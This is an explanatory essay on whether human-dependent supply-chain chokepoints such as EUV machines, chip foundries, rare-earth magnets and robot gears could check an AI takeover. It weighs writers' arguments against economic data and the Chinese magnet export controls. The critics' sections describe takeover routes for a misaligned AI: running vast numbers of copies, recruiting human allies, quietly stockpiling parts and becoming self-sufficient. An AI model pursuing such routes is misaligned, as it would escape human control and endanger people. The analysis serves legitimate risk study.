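# Human chokepoints in physical supply chains as a check on AI takeover

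## The argument, its five premises and its terms

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain and keep control over the world against human wishes. It could involve human extinction, but an AI that ruled over billions of living people would also fit the definition. Most writers on the subject have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. There is no scientific way to determine the odds of a takeover, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes in its plain-language account of how one might happen. The debate therefore relies on arguments, whose conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

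One argument for doubting that an AI takeover could succeed is that AI depends on human labour. An AI runs on chips in data centres and acts on the physical world only through machines or people. Chips fail and robots wear out, and people mine the metals, run the power stations, make the replacement parts and drive them to the factories. Some writers infer that people could stop a hostile AI by stopping work, or that an AI that understood its position would not attack while it still needed them. Others think the AI would win those people over, rely on the machines that already exist, or wait until robots had taken over the work.

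### A robot and a missing gear

Suppose a factory builds 100 robot arms a week, each with six joints and one precision gear in each joint. Only one firm makes gears of the right size and accuracy, and its machinists refuse to work. The factory uses 600 gears a week and has 3,600 in store, so the line stops after six weeks, even though the factory still has motors, cables and castings. The engineers start redesigning the joint around another maker's gear as soon as the machinists stop work, but the redesign and testing take nine months, so the factory builds no arms for about 33 weeks. The arms it has already sold keep working until they break.

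The gear firm is a chokepoint, a step in production that depends on very few suppliers, places or people and that nobody can replace quickly. The machinists' work is a human-only step, a task that no available machine can do reliably without people. Their refusal is an interruption, a deliberate human decision to stop a step. A closure, an export ban, a seizure or an act of destruction would also count, but an earthquake at the gear works would not, even though the factory would lose the same supply. The gears in store are a buffer stock, and the redesign is a substitution, the replacement of a missing input with another supplier, material, design or process. Production stops only if substitution takes longer than the buffer lasts. How long substitution takes depends partly on tacit knowledge, which workers have from experience and nobody has written down. If the machinists have a lot of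 it, a rival with a full set of drawings may still fail to make a usable gear.

Chokepoints are distinct from human-only steps. A fully automatic plant is a chokepoint if it is the only one of its kind. Repairing power lines is human-only work, but it is not a chokepoint because crews do it in every country. Human-only steps give people work they can withhold, and chokepoints make withholding it practical because few people have to agree.

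Writers on AI most often cite the making of advanced chips. According to *The Silicon Leash*, an essay by dnhkng on a personal blog, only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip, and ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. The essay estimates that a plant using these machines costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Even if those figures are rough, this step in the supply chain could not be replaced within a few months.

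### The five premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for worrying about takeover into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The fifth is that some AI systems' pursuit of power will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The argument from chokepoints is a reason to doubt that step, and it comes apart into premises in much the same way:

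1. Need: an AI that seizes and keeps control needs machines in the physical world.
2. Dependence: making those machines requires human-only steps, many of them chokepoints.
3. Interruption: people could stop those steps in time, and would.
4. No way round: the AI could not manage with existing machines, human helpers or another technology.
5. Duration: all this stays true long enough to matter.

The dependence premise has the broadest support. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, according to The Spectator. The need premise looks trivial by comparison, but its scope is open to dispute. An AI certainly needs computers to run on. Whether it also needs an army of robots depends on how it plans to rule, because it would need relatively few machines of its own if people obeyed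 it out of fear or self-interest.

The Interruption premise requires people to be both able and willing to act. They might have the power to close a factory and never use it because they have not noticed the danger, disagree about it, or are making too much money. The No way round premise is that none of three different alternatives would work, so a critic has to show only that one of them would. The Duration premise includes no date, so the same argument can be sound in one year and unsound ten years later.

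The full argument depends on all five premises, so moderate confidence in each does not amount to confidence in the whole. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a chance of about 33 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to arguments for alarm. Carlsmith combined his estimates for six premises to reach a probability of roughly 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI takeover by 2070, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Even if one of the five premises is false, it doesn't follow that an AI would win, because people might still defeat it by means unrelated to supply chains.

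### Three conclusions of very different strength

Writers who appeal to supply chains draw different conclusions from them. The most modest is that an AI could not kill everyone and survive. A stronger one is that it could not keep control of the world, and the strongest is that it could not take control at all.

An AI that killed everyone and survived would have taken control and kept it. So if no AI could take control, none could keep it, and if none could keep it, none could kill everyone and survive. The reverse does not follow, because an AI that needed human workers to survive might still govern them.

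The modest conclusion requires far less than the other two. It needs Dependence to hold on the day of the attack, and Need only in the weak sense that an AI must keep its own computers running. It doesn't need Interruption, because the workers would be dead and their work would stop without anyone detecting a plot, calling a strike or bombing a factory. No way round doesn't have to cover human helpers, since they would be dead too. A defender of the modest conclusion still has to show that the AI couldn't run on the surviving machines for long enough to rebuild an industry, and that it has no technology that makes the old industry unnecessary.

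Showing that an AI could not take control requires premises that were unnecessary when all humans were assumed dead. People must recognise the threat and act on it, and the AI must fail to find enough helpers among them. Need must also hold in a strong form, in which the seizure itself requires machines that the AI does not yet have. That is doubtful, because an AI that used existing weapons or human followers might seize power before any factory had used up its buffer stock. In the example above, the machinists' strike does not affect the robot maker's production for six weeks.

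The claim that an AI could not keep control is stronger on this point, because equipment wears out and the AI would have to replace it. But the workers who would have to stop the replacements would by then be living under the AI's rule, and it could reward those who kept working and punish those who refused. The claim also requires the AI to stay dependent on people for years after it seizes control, when it could use much of the world's industry to end that dependence.

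### Defenders of the argument

Jeffrey Heninger defended the modest conclusion in a post for the research group AI Impacts between April and June 2023 (AI Impacts, 2023). He was responding to Yudkowsky's picture of a defeat in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". Heninger argued that this would be suicide for the AI, because the power grid needs people to run it and make its spare parts. The graphics processors that AI systems run on also last only about five to seven years, and making them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few firms at each step and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads.

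He considered four objections. The first was that the AI might work out how to do everything itself. He answered that it would then be risking its whole future on untested skills. The second was that it might test them first. He replied that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The third was that it might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills. He thought this possible but harder than winning over a small chosen group, since these workers are many and live all over the world. The fourth was that it might not care about its own survival. He wrote that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power, though he allowed that murder-suicide happens among humans and remains a danger.

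One reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong, titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), objected that an AI able to kill everybody in one instant would by assumption be competent enough to have secured its independence already. That seems right, but Heninger can still usefully claim that independence has to come before the killing, and the work of becoming independent may be visible. Another reader expected the easiest path for an AI to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. If so, the modest conclusion is true but gives little comfort, since those humans would be living under a takeover. A third worried about a system strong enough to wreck civilisation but too careless to foresee its own need for maintenance, so that self-interest would not restrain it.

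The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a broader claim that covers control as well as extinction. In *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?*, a conversation recorded in May 2023, Wright and Lee (2023) discussed exactly how an AI would take over. In his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He added that few if any robots had the dexterity to repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

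*The Silicon Leash* concludes instead that people and a superintelligence would need each other and should strike a bargain, in which people have leverage but no veto. Its author, dnhkng, thinks that a superintelligence would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, and that an AI which took over by force would lose the tacit knowledge of engineers who no longer cooperated. But dnhkng also expects AI to destroy so many jobs that the economy that supports the chip industry fails.

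### Critics of the argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the main opposing case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed an AI that can do only what a person working remotely at a computer can do, whereas many earlier writers had imagined one far cleverer than any human, with weapons nobody had thought of. His case rests on how many copies could run. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the training computers to run copies. The number of copies is the computing power spent on training divided by the computing power that one copy uses in a year. Using estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky arrived at several hundred million copies running for about a year each, equal to something like 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population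 and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run even more copies.

He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. If that prospect is alarming, he argued, disembodied AIs should alarm us too. He conceded that people could in principle switch off the servers, which would make things harder for the AIs, but he expected a large population of them to find human allies and some property safe from shutdown.

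Karnofsky's case accepts Dependence, since even several hundred million remote workers cannot fit a gear into a robot's joint, and argues mainly against No way round and Duration. The AIs recruit people and operate machines at a distance, and in the case he thinks most likely, people have by then built large numbers of robots and weapons and connected AIs to them because it was profitable. A reply in the discussion at Understanding AI, evidently Lee's own, disputes the step from money to military force. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks what it would do next. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would report it. A remote island would need ports and airfields first, which might take years. This is persuasive against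 an AI that has to arm itself in secret, but much less so where companies and governments order the robots themselves and nobody has anything to hide.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI might not need today's industry to keep running, because the chips, solar cells and robots that already exist could give it a start from which to rebuild. An anonymous commenter on the AI Impacts post objects that the post's author never tried to solve the problems from the AI's side and so overlooked obvious partial solutions. The commenter agrees that an AI would need a habitable, populated Earth for at least some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long.

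Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could keep running and multiplying if every human died. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought this was more likely than not to happen within ten years, while Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty at less than 10 per cent.

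## The parts of a robot and the people and firms that supply them

The Dependence premise is easiest to check on one machine. A humanoid robot is a good choice because it could in principle do physical work in places laid out for people, such as mines and power stations, and because industrial robot arms contain many of the same motors, gears and bearings. Humanoids are still rare. According to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Chinese firms built 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total, while annual output of industrial robots was 556,000. An AI that needed millions of humanoids would therefore need the supply chain to grow enormously as well as keep running.

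The parts of one humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, according to the consultancy McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026). Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for 40 to 60 per cent of that. Sensors take 10 to 20 per cent, computers 10 to 15 per cent, and the frame and the battery 5 to 10 per cent each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its latest hands. Hands wear out fastest. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, puts the life of advanced robotic hands at less than one year in volume use, so a fleet would need a steady flow of spares even if nobody built another robot.

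### Motors, magnets, gears and screws

An actuator usually combines an electric motor, a gearbox or screw, bearings, a position sensor and drive electronics. The motor is easy to source because factories make similar ones in huge numbers for electric cars and industrial machines. McKinsey rates the risk of a bottleneck as low. The magnets inside the motor are a much bigger problem. Strong, compact motors use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which contain rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals.

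A mine crushes and concentrates the ore, a refinery separates the rare earths into oxides, and further plants turn the oxides into metal, alloy powder and finished magnets. China's share is larger at the later stages. According to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, China accounted for 60 per cent of mining, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of sintered magnets (made by pressing and heating powder) in 2024. In 2005 it made only about half of the world's sintered magnets. The IEA's mining figure covers only the four rare earths that matter most for magnets. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes of all rare earths in 2025, or 69 per cent.

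Replacing Chinese magnets would take years. The IEA reports that firms outside China often wait several years for magnet-making equipment and lack some of the practical know-how to make magnets to industrial specifications. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, only one supplier outside China sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a treatment that improves a magnet's performance, and that equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese equivalent. The blogger dnhkng says a rare-earth processing plant takes seven to ten years to build.

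Governments are trying to spread out production. *Weekly Review 32/2026* from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that the G7 countries agreed in June on a 2030 target that no single country outside the group should control more than 60 per cent of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. That looks ambitious, because the IEA projects that existing magnet plants outside China, including their planned expansions, would meet well under 20 per cent of non-Chinese demand in 2035.

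A motor spins too fast and too weakly to move a robot's arm directly, so most joints need a gear reducer, which trades speed for force. Many humanoids use strain-wave gears, in which a thin toothed cup flexes inside a rigid ring. McKinsey names Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and the Chinese newcomer Leaderdrive as the main makers, and says that adding capacity requires special tooling, precise measuring equipment and long testing before buyers approve the parts. Cycloidal gears, which use a rolling disc, are an alternative with a broader industrial base, but Roland Berger expects them to need one to three years to mature for humanoids.

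Some robot joints use a screw to push in a straight line. In a ball screw, small balls roll between the screw and its nut. A planetary roller screw uses threaded rollers instead and carries heavier loads. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. McKinsey is more worried about roller screws, for which SKF and a few Asian specialists face long lead times and buyers have few substitutes. But robot makers are adopting roller screws for higher payloads and more dynamic movement, which suggests a weaker, slower robot could do without them.

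Bearings and position sensors come from a wider range of places. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of capacity for precision bearings at 40 per cent, Japan's at 25 per cent and Germany's at 20 per cent. For position sensors, their shares are 40, 30 and 15 per cent. No country has more than 30 per cent of capacity for the boards that drive the motors.

Some of today's scarcity may be temporary. Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade publication, values the market for humanoid actuators and precision-motion parts at $150 million in 2024 and projects $9.86 billion by 2031. McKinsey attributes the thin supply to orders that are too small to justify dedicated production lines. It also describes a large automotive supplier that had no presence in humanoids and became a key supplier of actuators in under two years. A customer with enough money, human or AI, could place the large,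 multi-year orders that suppliers are waiting for. Gears and screws would still take time to make, but the number of firms able to make them could rise quickly.

### Sensors, batteries and the robot's computer

A robot that handles fragile or awkward objects needs to measure how hard it is pushing. Six-axis force/torque sensors in the wrist or ankle measure force along three directions and twist around them. McKinsey names ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot among a limited number of vendors. Much of the production effort goes into calibrating each sensor by checking its output against known loads and correcting it, and makers have automated little of this work. Carmakers buy few such sensors, so robot makers can't draw on a large automotive supply. Touch sensors for the fingers come mostly from start-ups and research-driven companies, which have not settled on a common design.

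Batteries are a much weaker chokepoint. CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI all mass-produce electric-car cells that would suit robots, and Chinese firms already put car-derived batteries into humanoids. A robot maker that switched suppliers would have to package and certify the new cells, but it could probably do that in months.

For a robot's main computer, most makers buy modules from the American chip designer Nvidia, chiefly from its Jetson series. MERICS counts Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot among the Chinese firms that were first to receive the latest module, Jetson Thor. But *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Unitree's G1 humanoid as "entirely decoupled from American components". Both accounts can be true if Unitree uses different computers in different products. The G1 suggests that a maker can build a working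 humanoid without an Nvidia module, though the robot may be less capable. Tesla also avoids Nvidia's modules, by adapting the computer from its cars.

Robot makers have gone less far in replacing Chinese parts with Western ones than the reverse. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that Tesla is forming a team in China to work with makers of sensors, motors and other components for Optimus. *Development of China’s Humanoid Robot Industry*, by the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, describes an effort to replace imported motion and power parts using China's electric-car suppliers. It notes that shrinking the parts to fit a robot is much harder than making them for a car.

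Final assembly of a robot is human-only work for now. Roland Berger's list of factory jobs that resist automation includes picking loose parts, unpacking components, sorting them into kits and assembling machines, particularly those with cables or hoses. A humanoid has 30 to 50 or more cables running through its moving joints, so building one involves work that robots do badly. But about 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, according to an official count cited by MERICS, so stopping one company would not stop the rest.

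### Where the chips come from

Nvidia designs chips but owns no plant that makes them, so it relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC dominates this business, with 73 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026 according to Counterpoint Research, and 72 per cent in the first according to TrendForce. In the second quarter of 2025, TSMC had 70.2 per cent, Samsung 7.3 per cent and China's SMIC 5.1 per cent, according to a TrendForce ranking reproduced in LaPedus's *TSMC Dominates Q2 Foundry Rankings*. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC is closing in on Samsung.

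These figures are shares of contract revenue, and they make TSMC look more technically unique than it is. Intel, which mostly manufactures its own designs, is not in the top ten. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest "2-nanometre" processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. A designer that lost access to TSMC could turn to either company, but it would have to rework its chip for a different process, and neither company could replace most of TSMC's output without spending years on new plants. Many of a robot's other chips, such as the controllers in its joints, don't need to be made in a leading-edge plant.

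Every foundry that makes leading-edge chips depends on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Inside each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors polished to near-atomic smoothness then direct the light onto the silicon. According to dnhkng, the technology took ASML 17 years and more than €6 billion to develop, and a machine costs $180–380 million.

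ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, including older types of machine, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German optics firm, is the most important of its thousands of suppliers. It is ASML's only source of lenses and mirrors, which makes it a second chokepoint. The blog longform.social quotes the annual report as saying that ASML would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not keep up its production.

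Lists of weak points in chipmaking often include two raw materials, high-purity quartz and neon. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made with high-purity quartz, then grow the crystals that they slice into wafers. Much of the best natural quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, but manufacturers can also synthesise very pure silica at a higher cost. Neon is used in the lasers of older lithography machines, which chipmakers still use for many layers of an advanced chip. Ukraine supplied about half of the chip industry's neon before 2022, according to dnhkng, but any country with large air-separation plants can add the equipment to collect and purify neon from air.

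### What happens when one part runs short

The Honest Sorcerer, in *The AI Takeover Has Arrived*, discusses the old thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paper clips. The author, a blogger with 20 years in manufacturing and supply chains, asks what would happen if the machine ran out of one critical component. The simplest answer comes from the fixed-proportions model, which economists also call a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. It treats a product as a recipe that allows no swaps. If one robot needs an amount aᵢ of input i, and the factory can get xᵢ of it in a month, then monthly output Y is

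Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ).

Each ratio is the number of robots that the supply of one input would allow, and the smallest ratio sets the output.

Suppose a factory needs 100 inputs to build 1,000 robots a month. Ninety-nine arrive in full, but the supply of the last, a small bearing, falls to 20 per cent of what the factory needs. The factory can then build only 200 robots a month. Output has fallen by 80 per cent, although average supply across the 100 inputs has fallen by only 0.8 per cent. Doubling the supply of the other 99 inputs would not raise output.

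Now suppose that the supply of a particular cable also falls, to 50 per cent. Output stays at 200, because the bearing still sets the limit. If the factory then finds all the bearings it needs, output rises only to 500. People who wanted to stop production would gain nothing immediate from cutting off the cable as well, but their opponent would have to fix both shortages to get back to full production.

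An input's price is a poor guide to how much damage losing it would do. According to the IEA, rare earths make up around 40 per cent of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1 per cent of the value of a car, and tripling their price would add only 0.1 per cent to the car's cost. But a carmaker without magnets can't finish its motors. Even sulphuric acid, one of the most common industrial chemicals, is described by the IEA as an important bottleneck in 2026 for processing copper, lithium and rare earths.

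The model is most accurate over a few weeks, when engineers have no time to change the recipe. With more time, they can make each product with less of a scarce input. After export controls in 2010, for instance, Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30 per cent, according to the IEA. If engineers cut the scarce input in each robot by the same proportion, the 20 per cent supply in the example would be enough for about 286 robots instead of 200. They might also design the input out, as a robot maker does when it replaces one kind of gear with another.

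The model also has to include the supply that reaches robot factories, which may be very different from the world's supply. If robots used 1 per cent of the world's magnets and production fell to 20 per cent of its former level, the remaining magnets would still be enough for twenty times as many robots. Robot makers could get them by outbidding carmakers, which would be cheap because magnets are such a small part of a robot's cost, or by persuading a government to give them priority. A shortage of force sensors would be harder to escape this way, because no comparably large industry buys them.

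### Three tests of a chokepoint

McKinsey calls a component high-risk when its supply may not keep up with growing demand. A high-risk part isn't necessarily a chokepoint, because dozens of small firms might make it and all be growing too slowly. Whether people could stop production by withholding a part depends on three things.

Concentration is the number of firms, places or people that would have to stop to remove most of the supply. That number depends on who is trying to cut the supply. China's government could restrict 94 per cent of the world's sintered magnets with one decision, but workers would have to organise across many companies to do the same.

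The time to substitute a part runs from its loss until an adequate replacement arrives in volume, including testing and qualification. Substitution can take much less time than building a copy of the lost plant, because a different design may do the same job.

The important measure of a buffer stock is how long it would last, and it lasts longer if supply is only partly cut. If supply falls to 20 per cent, a stock equal to four months' normal use lasts five months, because the factory draws only 80 per cent of its needs from the store. When the missing item is a machine, the machines already running also act as a buffer.

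A part is a chokepoint if its supply is highly concentrated and finding a substitute would take longer than the buffer of existing stock would last. Few firms publish how much stock they hold, so the buffers below are mostly inferred from how small, durable and costly each item is. The times marked "probably" are also estimates.

| Part | Concentration | Time to substitute | Buffer stock | Real chokepoint? |
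|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | Very high by country: China makes 94% | Several years | Potentially years at today's robot output | For mass production only |
| Strain-wave gears | High: a small group of makers | 1–3 years, with cycloidal gears | Probably weeks or months | Yes, for a few years at most |
| Precision screws | High: three firms make 90% of special ball screws | Probably 1–3 years | Probably weeks or months | Yes, for robots that need them |
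| Bearings | Moderate: China has 40% of capacity | Probably months | Probably months | No |
| Position sensors | Moderate: China has 40% of capacity | Probably months | Probably months | No |
| Force/torque sensors | High: a limited number of vendors | Probably 1–2 years | Probably weeks or months | Yes, for delicate work |
| Battery cells | Low: several large makers | Probably months | Probably weeks or months | No |
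| Robot computers | High: Nvidia leads | Probably 1–2 years | Potentially long: modules are small and store well | Doubtful |
| Leading-edge chip plants | High: TSMC has 73% of foundry revenue | 3–5 years for a new plant | Chips already in use last for years | Yes, with a delay |
| EUV machines | Total: one maker | Probably a decade or more | Installed machines keep working | For growth, less so for current output |
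| High-purity quartz | High: a few mines | Uncertain, with synthetic silica | Potentially long: quartz does not spoil | Doubtful |
| Neon | Moderate: half came from Ukraine before 2022 | Probably 1–3 years | Probably months | Weak |

Magnets are perhaps the most famous item on the list, but they fail the buffer test at today's volumes. According to Johnston, the US government's potential stockpile purchases in fiscal year 2025 included 450 tonnes of neodymium-iron-boron magnet block. If a humanoid contained 3 kilograms of magnets, a figure assumed for illustration, that amount would supply 150,000 robots, more than ten times the world's output in 2025. At a million robots a year, it would last about eight weeks. Stockpiling is also cheap: the IEA puts the net operating cost of holding a year's worth of exposed imports, for every country outside China, at around $200 million. An AI or a company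 that expected an interruption could stockpile magnets in advance, and large purchases would have many innocent explanations.

EUV machines pass the concentration test more clearly than anything else in the table, but if their production stopped, chip plants would keep using the machines they have until breakdowns and missing spare parts reduced output. Output would fall much sooner if ASML's engineers also stopped servicing those machines. Even then, the chips already inside robots and data centres would keep working. ASML therefore has great power to prevent new leading-edge capacity over several years, but much less to stop an AI that is moving within weeks.

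A robot maker would soon notice if it could no longer get gears, screws or force sensors, because these parts are specific to the design of a joint and a factory has little reason to hold a year's supply. But these chokepoints are new and could weaken as the market grows. There are few suppliers partly because the market is tiny, and a large enough market would probably attract more.

### Few firms and many hands

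Most published figures on supply chains are market shares, which show how many firms make a part but not how many people are needed to make it. If a monopolist's plant were fully automatic, it would have no workers who could strike, but a government could still close it, cut its power or block its exports.

Johnston estimates that an average of 670 people worked in rare-earth mines and mills in the United States in 2025. The country produced 51,000 tonnes that year, about 13 per cent of the world total. These few hundred workers could therefore withhold that share of the world's mined supply, but they could not stop production elsewhere. Mining is also the least concentrated step between the ore and the magnet.

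Robot assembly needs dexterous people in every factory, but any of the roughly 150 Chinese robot makers could in principle carry on if another stopped. Assembly workers would therefore have strong leverage only if they acted together across the industry, or if one company had pulled far ahead of the rest.

The calibration of force/torque sensors is a better candidate for both a chokepoint and human-only work, since there are few vendors and little of the process is automated. Robot makers could respond to a shortage by designing around the sensors or accepting clumsier robots. ASML is probably the strongest case. It has no competitor in EUV machines, and it sells only a few hundred very complicated machines a year, so it has little reason to automate their assembly. The same is probably true of Zeiss, which supplies the mirrors. Modern chip plants already move wafers between machines automatically,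 but engineers still maintain the equipment and use tacit knowledge to find out why a batch has failed.

The Dependence premise is therefore well supported for 2026, although its two halves often apply to different steps. Many of the tasks that only people can do, such as fitting cables, are common. Much of the concentration is in countries and companies, and their governments and managers have more power over it than the workers do.

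## What past supply interruptions did to production

Factories that ran out of an essential part have sometimes stopped, but more often they have slowed down, paid more or changed the product. The fixed-proportions model predicts that they would stop every time.

The effect of a shortage is hard to measure because when a supplier and its customer both sell less, the cause may be a recession rather than the shortage. Economists avoid this problem by studying natural disasters, which damage some suppliers and spare others for reasons unrelated to their customers' business.

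### How losses spread from firm to firm

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the March 2011 earthquake in north-east Japan and the tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident that followed. They used a credit-reporting agency's records to identify the suppliers and customers of roughly 750,000 firms, of which 20,861 had their headquarters in the disaster area. They grouped the other firms by how many supply links separated them from that area, counting a direct customer as one link away and a customer's customer as two. They then compared each group's sales growth with that of firms at least five links away in the same industry and prefecture.

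In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for direct customers than for the distant firms. It was 2.8 points lower for customers' customers and 3.1 points lower for direct suppliers. In the year before the earthquake, sales growth had not differed significantly between the groups.

Blocked roads or power cuts could have produced the same pattern, so the economists left out every firm based in the four worst-hit prefectures. They also found a similar pattern in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency and the power supply barely changed. When they replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect almost vanished. They also looked at firms with only one plant, since these could not have had a damaged factory of their own in the disaster area. Among these firms, the loss to direct customers was smaller, at 2.3 points.

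The four prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's GDP growth in the following year, and would have taken off 0.21 points if the damaged area had not traded with firms elsewhere. Industrial production fell by more than 40 per cent in the four prefectures at first, and by 13.4 per cent nationwide in April. A year after the earthquake, national production was growing at its earlier rate again, but production in the four prefectures was still about 3.5 per cent below its old level.

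Over a year, the fixed-proportions model overstates the loss of production. The Japanese data suggest that firms could replace some inputs with others to a modest degree. Over a few months, the model is much more accurate. The economists Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar found that after the same earthquake, the output of American subsidiaries of Japanese companies fell roughly in step with their imports of parts.

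Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied which inputs harm the firms that buy them when supply is interrupted. They used 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013, each of which lasted less than 30 days and caused more than $1 billion in damage. They identified suppliers and their customers from the disclosures that listed companies in the United States must make about any customer accounting for more than 10 per cent of their sales. For about 2,000 customer firms, they checked whether a disaster had struck the county of a supplier's headquarters, then compared sales growth at the firms with affected suppliers to growth at firms whose suppliers were unaffected.

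Having a supplier in a disaster area cut a firm's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' production costs on average. Customers lost significant sales only if the supplier made specialised products. The study measured specialisation by the type of goods the supplier's industry sells, its spending on research and its patents. Disasters did not hurt specialised suppliers more than others, so their customers probably lost sales because the products were harder to replace.

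For every dollar of sales that the damaged suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards to make up for the gap, which suggests that they had lost the business for good. Their other suppliers also sold less, as the fixed-proportions model predicts, because a factory short of bearings does not need its full order of cables.

Both studies probably understate how much production would fall if a true chokepoint were lost. They average over thousands of ordinary inputs, most of the damage was partial, and nobody was trying to prolong it. They also measure sales in money, so if a firm made fewer goods and charged more for them, its sales would fall less than its output.

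### Magnet licences and robots without arms

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week. By August, magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

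The licences also delayed Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that, within weeks, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the "magnet issue" had affected production. The robot's arms need motors that fit into a small space without overheating or breaking, according to Fortune, and Tesla was negotiating with China for a licence to import the magnets. In October 2026 Musk put the delay at two to three months and said "We had robots with no arms", according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk's target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*.

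This is the closest real case to the robot maker with a missing gear. Musk estimated the length of the delay himself, and he had reasons to blame somebody else for a late product. But the complaint dates from the month the licences began, which makes it more credible.

Tesla was building prototypes, so it can't have needed many magnets. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that China sent 512 tonnes of them to the United States in August 2026, 13 per cent less than the year before. At an assumed 3 kilograms per robot, even that weak month's exports would be enough for about 170,000 humanoids. Tesla's difficulty in 2025 was probably getting permission to buy magnets more than finding enough of them, and a robot maker without a licence can't solve that by outbidding carmakers.

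The licences for the seven elements were still in force at the start of December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025 China had announced much broader controls, which covered five more rare earths and applied to goods made abroad with Chinese material. It suspended them the next month, after Presidents Xi and Trump met. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

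China now uses the system selectively. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, and that shipments flowed freely to most countries but were held down to the United States and have been restricted to Japan since January. The state-run Global Times (2026), in *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, reports that the commerce ministry is ready to keep approving licences for Europe, and that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell 82 per cent in the first half of the year.

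Supplies of robot parts may be interrupted next. MarketBeat's *MP Materials Sees Robotics Demand Grow* reports that Ryan Corbett, the finance chief of the American magnet maker MP Materials, mentioned recently announced Chinese export controls on robotics products and components, including actuators. The report gives no details of the controls, and Corbett's company gains when buyers worry about China.

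Tesla recovered, but it still depends on Chinese suppliers. Musk now says the company must be able to make all the parts domestically. Yet in September 2026 Tesla approved the Chinese firms Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua to mass-produce Optimus components, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. By October it was building what it called its first production-quality robots in Fremont, California. Eighteen months after the magnets stopped arriving, a Chinese export ban could still badly damage the programme.

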